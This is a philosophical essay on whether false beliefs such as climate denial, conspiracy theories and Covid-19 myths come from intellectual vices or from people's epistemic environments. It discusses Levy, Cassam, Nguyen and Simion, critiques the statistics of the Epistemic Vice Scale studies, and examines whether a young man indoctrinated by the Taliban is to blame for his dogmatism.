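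Many people may not know how strongly climate scientists agree. According to research Levy cites, one of the most effective ways to improve people's beliefs about climate change is to correct their impression of the scientific consensus, provided that they first hear rebuttals of the deniers' usual arguments. This supports Levy's view better than Ben's case does. People who change their minds when they learn how far scientists agree were evidently already treating scientists' opinions as evidence, but were mistaken about what those opinions were.

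### Three meanings of "irrational"

Whether Ben is irrational depends partly on what the word means. People in this debate use it, or close relatives such as "unjustified", for at least three different failings:

- Responding badly to the evidence one has. Ben would do this if he accepted that an IPCC report was reliable and still rejected its conclusion because he disliked it.
- Failing to get evidence one should have. Suppose Ben suspects that an oil company pays for his favourite radio programme. He could find out in five minutes, but he never does.
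- Believing by unreliable means. The tourist with the altered map does this without making any mistake.

Levy has the first meaning in mind. He says the processes behind bad beliefs are rational because they "respond appropriately to evidence, as evidence", and he would readily grant that deniers rely on unreliable sources. Cassam's demand for a reliable method is closer to the third meaning. His claim that a conspiracy theorist's belief is unjustified may therefore not contradict Levy's claim that a climate change denier is rational.

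Psychologists also call a mental shortcut "ecologically rational" if it tends to give the right answer in its usual setting, however it works. For example, if you guess that the more familiar of two foreign cities is the larger, you will often be right. Levy makes a stronger claim about deference. He thinks it works because other people's opinions are evidence.

The second meaning causes the most trouble for Levy, because he mainly discusses what people do with evidence once they have it. In the symposium reply, he says he doesn't listen to climate change sceptics because doing so might weaken a belief he knows to be well justified. A denier could give the same reason for not listening to climate scientists. Levy accepts that luck determines which of them has the reliable sources. That may be right if neither has reason to doubt those sources, but Ben does have a reason to doubt his radio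 programme. His failure to check it isn't bad luck, even if he reasons perfectly well from what he hears on it.

### Shortcuts that others exploit

Levy explains denial by people's surroundings, much as the institutional account explained Rumsfeld's planning by his office. C. Thi Nguyen's July 2022 lecture, *Hostile Epistemology*, takes a similar approach but focuses more on what makes people easy to mislead. Nguyen rejects Cassam's choice between vices and blameless defects such as blindness. He argues that much of what makes us exploitable comes from doing the best we can with limited time and understanding, rather than from a vice or a defect.

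Nobody can investigate everything. In one week, for example, Nguyen did not look into the reliability of his children's new vitamins or the background of a doctor he saw at a clinic. We therefore need shortcuts, including some for deciding when to stop thinking about a question. But a shortcut works only in the right conditions, which other people can change. Nguyen chooses drinks with ugly labels because companies with beautiful ones tend to spend their effort on marketing. If enough customers did this, marketers would start designing ugly labels, and the shortcut would stop working.

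The same thing can happen to a shortcut for finding experts. Suppose someone trusts any organisation with an official-sounding name that publishes long technical reports. If 95 out of 100 such organisations are genuine, her shortcut works very well. Then lobbyists set up 60 fake ones, and the genuine share falls to 59 per cent. She has not changed, so if she wasn't gullible before, it is hard to see why she would be gullible now, at least until she finds out about the fakes.

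Nguyen suspects that many people stop investigating when an idea feels clear. This is a reasonable shortcut, since understanding something often feels that way. But people who don't care whether a theory is true can design it to feel as clear as possible, just as fast-food companies can make food delicious because they don't have to make it nutritious. The claim that climate scientists only want grant money offers an explanation for every climate study and takes a second to grasp, while the physics takes years. A manipulator must also keep people from discovering their mistake, for example by teaching them in advance to distrust anyone who might point it out. Perhaps Ben's friends told him about the grant money before he heard from any scientist.

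A broadcaster could exploit our taste for clarity without planning to, just by keeping the programmes that attract the most listeners. A food company that keeps its best-selling recipes will end up exploiting our taste for sugar and salt in the same way.

Oliver, the 9/11 conspiracy theorist, might be a victim of something similar. Nguyen suggests that an organisation could have imitated the signs of expertise well enough to win Oliver's trust, and then told him whom to distrust. We all rely on some institutions to tell us which experts to believe, so in this respect Oliver is doing what everybody does. Nguyen offers this only as a possible explanation, and we would need evidence about how Oliver found his sources to show that it is correct.

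Cassam can accept much of this, since he already allows for the influence of circumstances. His distinction between vices and defects applies only to failings, and using a sensible shortcut isn't one. The objection is stronger against the habit of looking for a character flaw first. Nguyen says that epistemic vice "surely exists" and describes his approach as a counterbalance.

Nguyen also leaves more room for criticism than Levy does. He holds that we are responsible for noticing signs of error and revising our shortcuts, so long as we have access to those signs. Suppose Ben's radio programme predicted ten years ago that temperatures would fall, and they rose. If Ben knows this and still trusts the programme about the climate, we can fairly criticise him. If the presenter has persuaded him that officials altered the temperature records, he may not realise that the prediction failed, and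 criticism is harder to justify.

### Does Levy make rationality too easy?

Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy about the remedy for false beliefs. They compare these beliefs to obesity, which governments can reduce more effectively by changing the food supply than by urging people to eat better. But they deny that someone who uncritically believes a favourite podcaster about climate change is rational, and think that calling such a person rational discredits a good policy.

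Simpson and Handfield's main complaint, which they take from Alex Worsnip, is that the people Levy describes know that many others disagree with them. Levy therefore has to show that it is rational to trust one's own side so much and everyone else so little, not only that it is rational to trust people. Levy illustrates what happens to people who won't defer with some nineteenth-century explorers who ignored what indigenous people knew about diet, although it could have saved the explorers' lives. Simpson and Handfield reply that the explorers constantly deferred to others, about navigation for instance, but wouldn't defer to outsiders.

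Simpson and Handfield also imagine a follower of a clever and charismatic cult leader who has predicted the end of the world. When the date passes, the leader explains why the world will really end in twelve months. The follower, now a little worried, asks another apparently credible person, who tells her she has joined a cult. A rule of deferring to authorities can't help her, since the two authorities disagree. But she can see that something is wrong without checking the leader's astronomy.

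Their last objection is that the remedy, a cleaner environment, requires somebody to decide which journals and experts deserve a prominent place, and nobody can do that well by deferring uncritically. A community needs some people to question what others have found as well as some to rely on it.

Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that they have misread him, partly because of how he presented his view. He thinks deference is rational because testimony is evidence, which people use to revise their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way. His argument does not rest on deference helping groups to succeed. People can respond faultlessly to testimony and still go wrong, as patients did for most of history when they trusted their doctors. He also thinks people do not defer uncritically, since they automatically consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, and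 whether the claim is plausible. The order of names on a ballot paper, for example, seems to influence only voters who know nothing else about the candidates.

The first part of this reply is convincing, because the book does distinguish the two kinds of rationality. The second part is less convincing, since Levy had recommended "relatively unquestioning deference to authoritative sources because they're authoritative", which a reader could understandably take to mean uncritical deference.

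Levy is also wary of the lesson Simpson and Handfield draw from the cult. He argues that if we discounted everyone who seemed to be explaining away a failed prediction, we would have to discount climate scientists, because sceptics accuse them of switching from "global warming" to "climate change" when the winters stayed cold. He thinks we should be very slow to conclude that experts are wrong, and should consult other experts first. This is a good reason not to adopt a crude rule. But the cult leader named a date and the date passed, whereas a warming world can still have cold winters, and most people can understand that difference. The follower has also consulted someone else, as Levy recommends, so by his own standard she should probably start to doubt the leader.

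The disagreement is about trust. Levy now says that the mistake of people with bad beliefs lies in their "false (but nonculpable) background beliefs about who is reliable". The Bayesian example left this open. Such a belief is plausibly nobody's fault if a person grew up among deniers and has never met a climate scientist, but that is less plausible for a man who trusts university scientists about cancer and earthquakes and began to distrust them about the climate only when they proposed a tax on his fuel.

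Dan Williams, one of the critics in the symposium, has a different explanation for people like this man. As Levy reports it, Williams thinks that people reason in a biased way when being wrong does them little harm and bias benefits them. One person's false belief about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but people who give up such a belief might lose their friends. Levy replies that people defer and think superficially about everything, and that we notice it more in politics. For example, people also overestimate how well they understand flush toilets. This shows that people overestimate their knowledge of most things, but not that they choose whom to trust as sensibly in politics as they do for household repairs.

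Experiments do not easily settle the matter. In one that Levy cites, people on the American right were 15 per cent more likely to support a liberal policy if they heard that Donald Trump endorsed it. Levy could say that they took the endorsement as evidence that the policy was good, while Williams could say that they were being loyal. Testing whether they would still follow Trump's lead when a mistake would cost them money would help decide between these explanations.

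Williams also objects that Levy would have to call white supremacist beliefs rational for many people in a society whose authorities taught those beliefs. Levy accepts this. The implication is less troubling than it sounds, because a belief that is rational in his sense can still be false and do enormous harm.

Levy is less willing to defend belief in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about satanic child abuse at the highest levels of government, for which the evidence is extremely thin. He suggests that many people who profess to believe it don't, and are trolling, showing support for their side, or enjoying themselves. That may well be true, but it conveniently lets him set aside the cases that fit his theory worst by saying they aren't beliefs. He needs some way of telling sincere deniers from insincere ones that doesn't depend on how reasonable they seem.

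### Resisting evidence without a vice

Suppose that Ben does respond badly to evidence. Simion (2024), in *Resistance to Evidence, Epistemic Responsibility, and Epistemic Vice*, argues that we still needn't find a vice responsible, because people with excellent intellectual characters sometimes resist evidence too. A careful and fair-minded engineer might refuse, just once, to accept good evidence that her own bridge is unsafe. Her good character doesn't make the refusal any better, so a bad character can't be what makes it wrong.

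Jason Baehr brings character in more subtly. He distinguishes people whose evidence is poor because they inquired lazily from people who respond badly to evidence available to them. On his account, a belief is justified if the person's evidence appears to support it. But if the person's own agency did much to shape that evidence, they must also have acted in a way "consistent with intellectual virtue". This condition would count against Ben if he had carefully avoided everyone who might disagree with him.

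Simion objects that the condition is either too weak or too strong. Virtuous people are fallible, so they can lapse occasionally and still be virtuous. Requiring people to do what a virtuous person would do in their situation doesn't help, because the engineer is virtuous and she refused to accept the evidence. If we instead define a truly virtuous person as one who would never lapse, hardly anyone's beliefs would be justified.

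Baehr might answer that the refusal was out of character, and that he is talking only about what virtuous people do when exercising their virtue. A generous woman who snubs a beggar isn't acting generously. This seems fair, but it doesn't rescue the explanation by character. If we ask why the engineer's refusal isn't an exercise of intellectual virtue, the natural reply is that she ignored good evidence, which was our original complaint.

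Simion concludes that we should start with the value of knowledge and use it to explain the intellectual virtues. Open-mindedness is a virtue in most people because it helps them learn from others, but it may not be one in an expert on climate change if it leads her to revise her views whenever a layperson is sceptical. Simion likewise explains what is wrong with resisting evidence in terms of knowledge and whether it was available. Cassam also starts from knowledge, but Simion's approach lets us criticise a single case of resisting evidence without deciding whether it expresses a vice.

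Simion and Levy agree that good people can have bad beliefs, but they may explain those beliefs differently. If Ben could have known that human activity is warming the climate, Simion's approach gives us a reason to say that he failed, however good his character is. Levy would answer that a fact isn't really available to people who have reason to distrust everyone who could tell them about it. Whether the fact is available probably varies from one denier to the next. A woman who has never heard how far climate scientists agree may only need to hear it from someone she trusts. Ben has already heard it, but it won't help him until he has a reason to think that the scientists would have said something different if the climate were not warming.

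## Covid-19 misinformation: do measured vices predict false belief?

Levy and Simion both argue that people with good intellectual characters can hold bad beliefs. Bad beliefs might still be much more common among people with bad intellectual characters, and testing this requires measuring intellectual vice in many people. The philosophers Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin tried to do so in May 2020, when myths about Covid-19 were spreading so fast that the World Health Organization was publishing corrections. In *Epistemic vice predicts acceptance of Covid-19 misinformation* (2021), they report that intellectual vice was more strongly associated with believing these myths than politics, education or reasoning skill was.

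### Ten statements about yourself

Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin's Epistemic Vice Scale consists of ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A person's score is the average. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* (2021) describes how they developed it. They started with five vices from the philosophical literature: closed-mindedness, sloppiness, obstinacy, apathy (a lack of curiosity) and diffidence (avoiding embarrassment even at the cost of learning something). They wrote 80 statements, asked six experts and then 20 laypeople to rate them, and had 40 left after a pilot study.

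They then gave the 40 statements to 799 American adults on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and looked at which answers tended to go together. The ten statements they kept fell into two groups instead of five. Four measure indifference to truth, for example "I am not very interested in understanding things", and six measure rigidity, for example "I tend to make decisions based on my gut feeling".

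Philosophers carefully distinguish closed-mindedness, sloppiness and obstinacy, but in these answers the three formed a single factor, rigidity. No statement about diffidence remained in the scale. More importantly for Oliver's case, gullibility was not among the five vices, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover "excessive malleability", which is probably the closest to it. So we can't use the scale to find out whether gullible people believe more falsehoods.

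### How strong is the link?

Meyer and colleagues recruited 998 American adults for the Covid-19 survey, again on Mechanical Turk. Participants rated ten myths from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Eleven per cent accepted that 5G networks spread the virus, and 23 per cent accepted that holding your breath for ten seconds without discomfort shows you don't have it.

The correlation between vice scores and misinformation scores was 0.76, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Vice scores therefore accounted for about 58 per cent (0.76 squared) of the variation in misinformation scores. The other measures were much weaker predictors on their own.

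| Measure | Share of variation in misinformation scores |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Vice Scale | 58% |
| Dogmatism scale | 22% |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 15% |
| Political affiliation | 9% |
| All demographic measures together, including politics and education | 37% |
| Everything except the vice scale | 58% |
| Everything including the vice scale | 67% |

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Scores on it had a correlation of −0.39 with acceptance of misinformation, about half the size of the vice scale's correlation. People with more education accepted more myths, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

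The 58 per cent means that if we predicted everyone's misinformation score from their vice score, our typical error would be about a third smaller than if we predicted the average for everyone. That is impressive for ten statements, but it does not mean that vice caused 58 per cent of the false beliefs.

Other figures are less impressive. Once we account for participants' other characteristics, including age, religion, personality and reasoning, the vice scale explains only nine percentage points more of the variation. Among the 288 people without a bachelor's degree, the correlation falls to 0.48, so the scale explains 23 per cent of the variation. Meyer and colleagues call the results for such subgroups "qualitatively the same", and the link does remain, but it is much weaker. This matters because 68 per cent of their participants had a degree, compared with 32 per cent of the general population.

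### Restating the belief, or just agreeing

One of the rigidity statements is about tending to feel "sure about my views even if I don't have much evidence". Anyone who is sure that pepper prevents Covid-19 is sure of something without much evidence, so the scale may partly restate what it is supposed to predict. Oliver's gullibility raised the same problem, but here we can check it against the indifference statements, which don't mention confidence or evidence. They correlate with misinformation slightly more strongly (0.72) than the rigidity statements do (0.68), so this kind of overlap can't be the main reason for the result.

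A more serious worry is that some participants may tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. The researchers worded all ten vice statements so that agreeing counts as vice, and all ten myths so that accepting them counts as being misinformed. Someone who agrees with every statement, perhaps to finish quickly and get paid, will look both vicious and misinformed.

A small share of participants who agree with nearly everything can produce a strong correlation between vice and misinformation scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 participants answer carefully. Their vice scores average 2 and their misinformation scores average 1.5 (with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5), and the two are uncorrelated. The other 100 agree with nearly everything and score 4.5 on both. The correlation for the whole group is then about 0.7.

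The first survey shows signs of something like this. Half of the 40 statements were reversed, such as "I want to understand things", so that disagreeing counted as vice. When Meyer and colleagues analysed the answers, the statements grouped by the direction of their wording rather than by vice. The statements where agreement meant vice correlated at 0.64 with belief in conspiracy theories, and the reversed ones at only 0.22. The researchers suspected response bias and dropped every reversed statement. This gave them a tidier scale, but reversed statements are a standard way to catch people who agree with everything. Dropping them also means the researchers chose statements partly for their correlation with conspiracy belief, which they later used to test the scale.

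The Covid-19 survey included some checks on how people answered. About nine in ten participants accepted two true statements about the virus, so most people were not answering at random, but someone who habitually agrees with statements would have accepted those too. A false statement that the United States gained independence in 1912 is a better test. The average answer was 1.70 out of 5, so most people rejected it. But the standard deviation was 1.23, which is only possible on that scale if some people marked the statement as true. It would be useful to know how far the correlation of 0.76 falls when those people are excluded.

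Self-reports can also err in the other direction. Cassam calls some vices "stealthy" because having them stops people from noticing them. Rumsfeld, for example, probably would not have agreed with the statement "I tend to be too confident in my opinions". Meyer and colleagues expect such blind spots to make the link between vice and false belief look weaker than it is. Studies comparing people's reports of their own intellectual humility with other people's reports of it have had mixed results. One study that Meyer and colleagues cite found a positive correlation, and another found a weak one that was not statistically significant. In *Fake news, conspiracy theorizing, and intellectual vice*, Meyer and Alfano argue from two further surveys that self-report is adequate, because a simple questionnaire predicted how many fake news articles and conspiracy theories people accepted. But a habit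 of agreeing could also produce that result if those questionnaires were worded in the same way.

### What other measures find

Other studies used different instruments. *Beliefs in Misinformation About COVID-19 and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, a nationally representative survey, also found that people with more rigid opinions on these two subjects believed more misinformation about them. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* tested 15 traits. People who accepted misinformation tended to do worse on cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking, and were more likely to find impressive-sounding nonsense profound. Intellectual humility made no significant difference, though the researchers had predicted it would. By contrast, *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that humility helps people reject pseudoscience without making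 them sceptical of everything.

The evidence on gullibility is weaker. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* measured credulity directly and found a correlation of 0.23 with conspiracy beliefs, which explains about 5 per cent of the variation. The correlation for mistrust was slightly higher, at 0.30.

Together, these studies make it likely that some intellectual failings are associated with some false beliefs, but they give much less reason to think the association is generally as strong as 0.76.

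### Most believers may not have the vice

A vice can promote a false belief even when most believers lack the vice, as the earlier example of a town rumour showed. This can happen even if the link is stronger than in that example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of a town's 1,000 people are gullible, and that 30 per cent of the gullible people hold a false belief, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else.

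| | Hold the belief | Don't hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not gullible | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

About 43 per cent of the believers (60 of 140) are gullible, so if we accused every believer of gullibility, we would be wrong more often than right. The correlation in this town is 0.23, the same as the correlation between credulity and conspiracy beliefs.

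Gullibility doesn't explain the belief of all 60 gullible believers. If the 200 gullible people had held the belief at the same 10 per cent rate as everyone else, 20 of them would still have held it. So at most about 40 of the 140 believers hold the belief only because they are gullible, assuming that gullibility causes the difference in rates and never protects anyone from the belief.

The link was much stronger in the Covid-19 survey, so vice scores are more informative there. Of the 78 people with high vice scores, 80 per cent accepted roughly five or more of the ten myths, compared with 2 per cent of the 751 people with low scores. The published percentages imply that high scorers make up just under half of the people who accepted that many myths, and that most of the rest had middling scores. So if the answers were sincere, a person who believes half of these myths probably has some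 of the failings on the scale. Accepting only a couple of myths is much weaker evidence of these failings. Among the roughly 280 people who accepted at least two, about 30 per cent had low vice scores and only about 26 per cent had high ones.

### Which came first?

Meyer and colleagues claim only that vices and beliefs are associated, since they measured both at the same time. The beliefs might have come first, just as Oliver's distrust of officials might have come from his theory. Peels grants that beliefs and vices can shape each other. A third factor might also produce both. *Beliefs in Misinformation About COVID-19 and the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* mentions one candidate, cutting oneself off from contrary information, which strengthens rigid beliefs.

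Experiments can do more to settle the direction of causation. Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, describes one in which a brief message in favour of open-minded thinking made people less likely to believe false information. This suggests that how people think affects what they believe. But a brief message can hardly have changed anyone's character, so the experiment supports Cassam's claims about ways of thinking and doesn't test his claims about character traits.

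### Conspiracy mentality and the curiosity problem

In 2016, before the Epistemic Vice Scale existed, Cassam relied on psychological research into conspiracy theories. Viren Swami and colleagues had found that the best predictor of belief in one conspiracy theory is belief in others. In one of their studies, people who accepted conspiracy theories about the 2005 London bombings tended to be politically cynical. In another, they made up a conspiracy theory about the success of the drink Red Bull in Austria, and people who believed in the paranormal were more likely to accept it.

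The Red Bull study is the more interesting for vice epistemology. Since the theory was new, nobody could have picked it up from friends or a favourite radio programme, so differences between people must explain at least part of why some accepted it. But those differences need not be vices. Someone might find the story plausible because they have spent years among people who distrust big companies.

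Bruder and colleagues designed the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire to measure a general tendency to blame important events on conspiracies. They found that this tendency correlated with paranormal beliefs and paranoid thinking but was distinct from them. Cassam counts this tendency as a character trait. However, the questionnaire's statements are rather close to the beliefs it predicts. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to identify the psychological factors associated with conspiracy theory* quotes one of them: "There are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions." A person could agree with that after reading a factual history of the CIA, without being prone to blame events on conspiracies.

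Swami and colleagues also reported that belief in conspiracy theories was associated with intellectual curiosity, an active imagination and a liking for new ideas. This is awkward for Cassam because most people would call these traits virtues. He answers that they become vices when good judgement and healthy scepticism don't restrain them.

That is a sensible description of some people, perhaps including Oliver, who reads a great deal. But a *lack* of curiosity is a vice on the Epistemic Vice Scale, and according to a press release from Universität Hamburg (2021), the people who resisted the Covid-19 myths were curious. If both curiosity and the lack of it can count as the vice behind a false belief, a vice explanation is available whatever the psychologists find.

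The same survey of 998 people also covered conspiracy theories, including one about 9/11, and Meyer and colleagues found that indifferent people were more likely to believe those too. This counts against reconciling the findings by saying that different falsehoods attract different people, on the grounds that working through a theory about demolition charges takes some curiosity while believing that pepper kills a virus takes none. The two bodies of research therefore seem to conflict. One possible reason is that habitual agreers would appear both to be incurious and to believe conspiracy theories. To answer the objection, Cassam would have to say in advance how much curiosity, combined with how little judgement, makes a vice.

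### Smells, sweets and character

All this assumes that people have fairly stable intellectual traits. Situationists doubt that, because they think circumstances explain conduct much better than character does. Their best-known experiments concern moral conduct. In one, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a person who seemed to need help. Whether they stopped depended largely on whether they thought they were late.

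Mark Alfano, who later helped to create the Epistemic Vice Scale, extended the argument to intellectual traits. He pointed to experiments in which people think more creatively and flexibly after receiving sweets, solving anagrams or watching a comedy. He concluded that many people are creative, flexible or curious only when something trivial has put them in a good mood. Alfano also thinks that the labels people apply help to produce vices. A boy who keeps hearing that he is incurious may stop asking questions. On this view, the questionnaire still measures something, because accepting a label can affect what a person does.

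Cassam replies that Alfano's examples are virtues, which may well be rare, whereas gullibility and closed-mindedness are all too common. He also thinks it absurd that Oliver's views on 9/11 might depend on the weather or a pleasant smell, which seems right, since Oliver has held them through all kinds of weather. (Cassam's other reply, that traits need not be consistent to be real, came up with Oliver's mortgage.)

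Cassam is less convincing about circumstances that aren't trivial. He notes that belief in 9/11 conspiracy theories correlates strongly with exposure to them, but says this doesn't help situationists because it is "entirely unsurprising". An unsurprising cause can still be the main cause. Levy's explanation of climate change denial relies on this sort of circumstance, so a successful reply to Alfano would still leave it unanswered.

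Peels gives the fullest assessment of whether situationism defeats vice explanations of extreme beliefs, and concludes that it doesn't. He notes that many results in social psychology have failed to replicate, and that Alfano has withdrawn some of his earlier arguments for this reason. But Peels assumes for the sake of argument that the experiments are sound.

His main replies are that vices can be limited to certain subjects, that they come in degrees, and that robust traits may exist but be uncommon. Some vices also require little consistency. A man who believes extravagant claims on almost no evidence 30 per cent of the time is gullible, even if he is sensible the rest of the time, whereas a man who lies that often isn't honest.

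Peels uses experiments on bystanders to argue that some people have robust traits. Between 75 and 85 per cent of people help someone in need when they are alone, but only 10 to 31 per cent do so when others are present and do nothing. Peels infers that those who still help have a robust disposition to do so. The inference doesn't work if the experimenters observed each person only once. If everyone helped on one such occasion in five, about 20 per cent would help in any given experiment, even though nobody was more helpful than anyone else. Repeated measurements are better evidence, and they support Peels. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which people's scores for intellectual humility were highly stable over five months.

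Peels adds that rare vices can explain extreme beliefs because extreme beliefs are rare too. That may be true of terrorists, but it fits conspiracy theories badly, since 40 per cent of the 799 people in the first survey for the Epistemic Vice Scale thought at least one of five conspiracy theories was probably or definitely true.

So situationism does not defeat vice explanations, but Peels accepts that it should make them more modest. He wants anyone who offers one to say which subjects the vice covers, how consistent it has to be, and how much circumstances contribute. He also separates two questions that people often confuse: why one American believes QAnon and his neighbour doesn't, and why so many Americans believed it in 2023. A vice may help to answer the first, but it can't answer the second, because other countries and periods have had plenty of dogmatic people and no QAnon.

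### Can people protect themselves?

Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, doubts that training people out of the vices that may cause belief in misinformation would achieve much. He argues that no method most people could reasonably be expected to use would largely protect them from misinformation on social media.

Millar first objects that the Covid-19 study used especially implausible claims. Becoming less rigid might stop someone from believing that pepper prevents the disease, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them from believing that vaccines are dangerous or that fraud was rampant in the 2020 election, the sorts of claims that do the most damage. This is a fair criticism of that study. The companion paper covers fake news articles and political conspiracy theories, and the vice scale predicts belief in those too. But once the other measures are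 included, the scale adds only five percentage points for fake news and three for conspiracy theories, so Millar's suspicion may be largely right.

He also argues that even falsehoods people don't believe make their opinions less accurate, partly by cancelling out the benefit of accurate information. This would affect even someone with no vices. He doubts that the vices are curable, because a person who is happy to admit having strong opinions about things he knows little about is unlikely to take a course on the importance of evidence.

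The experiment with the brief message gives some reason to be more hopeful about this. So does *The Higher You Think of Yourself, the Harder You Fall* (Secară and Opre, 2025), which presents overconfidence as a changeable predictor of falling for fake news. For Millar, the important question is whether such changes last, and he notes that there is no good evidence that teaching critical thinking improves it over the long term.

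Millar argues that stopping to think before believing what they read helps people filter out only claims that conflict with what they already know. Most people know little about vaccine science or election security, and social media algorithms tend to show them claims that fit their existing beliefs. He concludes that we should change the platforms rather than the users, which is close to Levy's remedy for polluted environments.

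Millar's standard is high, since a method can fail to protect most people from most misinformation and still be worth using. He partly concedes this when he says that better habits would leave people with fewer false beliefs. His argument also doesn't excuse every believer. Thirteen per cent of the participants said that drinking methanol, ethanol or bleach prevents Covid-19, and if they meant it, thinking briefly about what bleach does should have changed their minds.

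## A young man indoctrinated by the Taliban: is he to blame for his dogmatism?

People who could have corrected a false belief by thinking for a minute are fairly easy to blame. Heather Battaly's best-known example is a much harder case: a young man in the Swat valley, in northern Pakistan, who is dogmatic mainly through bad luck, "including the bad luck of being indoctrinated by the Taliban". *The Anatomy of Vice* uses the example to ask whether someone can have an epistemic vice without being to blame for it.

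According to openDemocracy's *Pakistan Taliban's successful marriage of dogma and custom*, the militant leader Fazlullah had virtual control of the valley between 2007 and 2009, and his supporters attacked girls' schools, barbers, music shop owners and suspected informers. A boy growing up there probably heard little open disagreement. Suppose he now believes that schooling corrupts girls, and refuses to consider any objection from his aunt, a former teacher. He is then dogmatic by Battaly's definition, because he won't engage seriously with alternatives to a belief he already holds.

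### How he became dogmatic

Cassam's two conditions for blame are harm and responsibility. The young man's dogmatism clearly meets the harm condition, since it keeps him from learning what his aunt knows. Whether he is responsible for it is harder to settle. Cassam distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. One is acquisition responsibility, which is responsibility for acquiring the vice, for instance through one's earlier choices.

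Zagzebski, following Aristotle, regards vices as acquired defects, and thinks we hold people responsible for their virtues and vices partly because these take time to develop. On this view, people become open-minded by imitating others and practising until it becomes a habit. Whether or not this is right about virtues, Cassam thinks it is implausible for vices, because arrogant and closed-minded people don't usually have to work at being that way.

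The young man may be an exception, because indoctrination is a kind of training. He may have spent years reciting answers, copying older boys and practising contempt for objections, much as Zagzebski describes. He still isn't responsible for acquiring his dogmatism, because he was a child and other people chose the training. Acquisition responsibility depends on who made the choice, not on how long the habit took to form. Suppose a newspaper columnist discovers at thirty that readers like him never to admit a mistake, and he refuses to admit any until the refusal becomes automatic. He has acquisition responsibility for his dogmatism.

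Such columnists are probably rare. In *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, Tanesini (2020) reports that Cassam thinks people typically lack acquisition responsibility because they form their characters in childhood. If so, the young man is less unusual than he seems. A woman raised in Surrey by parents who never changed their minds about anything didn't choose her upbringing either. If blame required acquisition responsibility, hardly anyone would deserve blame for their vices.

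### Whether he can change

Cassam therefore relies mostly on revision responsibility. People are revision responsible for a vice, however they acquired it, if they can now change it through their own efforts. The efforts have to be mental, so people who can cure their insomnia with pills are not revision responsible for it.

Nobody can stop being dogmatic at will, as one can stop talking. But Cassam thinks people often have "managerial" control over their traits, which means they can change them indirectly, through practice or by changing their behaviour and letting their attitudes follow. A dogmatic boss might ask a colleague to argue the other side before every decision. He may not really listen at first, but find after a year that he has started to. Tanesini shares Cassam's optimism about such methods but notes that whether they work is an empirical question. Millar's doubts about the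 lasting effects of teaching critical thinking apply here too.

To do anything similar, the young man would have to notice his dogmatism, see it as a fault, want to change and know how, all of which is doubtful. His teachers probably praise his dogmatism as steadfastness, and the people he admires share it. Cassam adds that he may have no practical way to tackle the vice in a place that constantly reinforces it. Asking someone to argue the other side, which is harmless in an office, could have been dangerous in Swat in 2008.

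The excuse that the young man can't change works only if "can change" means "can change in practice". In principle he can, since other people have left extremist movements. Cassam leaves open in his opening chapter which sense matters, but Driver, whom Dolin quotes, favours the practical one. She says we blame stupidity when we regard it as wilful and think that "behavior modification is a realistic option".

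What we can realistically expect of a person depends on where they live. Suppose the young man moves to Lahore and shares a flat with two students who argue about everything and tell him he never listens. On his first day, he is hardly more responsible for his dogmatism than he was in Swat. After three years, we could reasonably expect some effort from him, even though he had the same bad childhood.

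According to Tanesini, however, Cassam accepts that some people are responsible for a vice even though they are unaware of it or don't want to change, because they are at fault for being that way. He needs some exception like this because dogmatic people are bad at noticing their own dogmatism. If being unaware were always an excuse, it would often excuse the most dogmatic people.

But the young man is unaware of his dogmatism too. Presumably the difference is that some people have had a chance to find out. A man whose wife, sister and business partner have each told him that he never listens has had three chances and laughed at each one, while the young man in Swat may have had none. So we can't always judge revision responsibility only by what a person can do now. We may also need to know what opportunities they have wasted.

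### Criticism without blame

Cassam concludes that the young man may well not be blameworthy, but still counts the man's dogmatism as a vice. This is why his definition of a vice includes the phrase "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible". Cassam writes that the young man is "not completely off the hook" for his dogmatism or his attitude towards women.

Cassam uses "reprehensible" to mean only that something deserves some criticism, so the word may not exclude anything. We criticise maps for leaving out roads, and a tenor for a thin voice he was born with. If criticising something just means pointing out that it falls short of a standard, we can criticise a blind person's eyes. Cassam is surely right that it would be "wildly inappropriate" to criticise someone for being blind, but then he has to explain why it is appropriate to criticise a man for dogmatism that the Taliban instilled in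 him.

Part of Cassam's explanation is that dogmatism is not by nature impossible to revise, and that other people can change theirs and may deserve blame if they don't. This might justify putting dogmatism on a list of vices, but it gives no reason to criticise this man. Most adults who are bad at mental arithmetic could improve with practice, but a few can't because they have a learning disability. It would be very odd to tell one of those few that his arithmetic merits criticism because his neighbour could improve hers.

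Cassam seems to see the problem, because he adds that dogmatists would be open to criticism even if dogmatism were incurable. He argues that the trait reflects badly on them insofar as it defines what kind of thinker they are. Blindness limits what people can know, but it doesn't make them worse thinkers.

This is a better explanation, though Tanesini points out that Cassam says little about what makes a feature part of who someone is. She borrows an account from the philosopher David Shoemaker, on which a feature belongs to a person's "deep self" if it helps cause their commitments (values they endorse) and cares (attitudes they identify with), and also fits with the content of both. The young man's dogmatism easily qualifies if it keeps him loyal to his teachers and he is proud of that loyalty. A disability may limit what someone can care about, but what they care about doesn't usually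 express the disability.

To note a defect in the young man is to say that something doesn't work well. To criticise him, in Cassam's sense, is to say that he is a bad sort of thinker. To blame him is also to imply that he is responsible for being one. So "reprehensible" does have a use, but only if it means more than "deserving some criticism".

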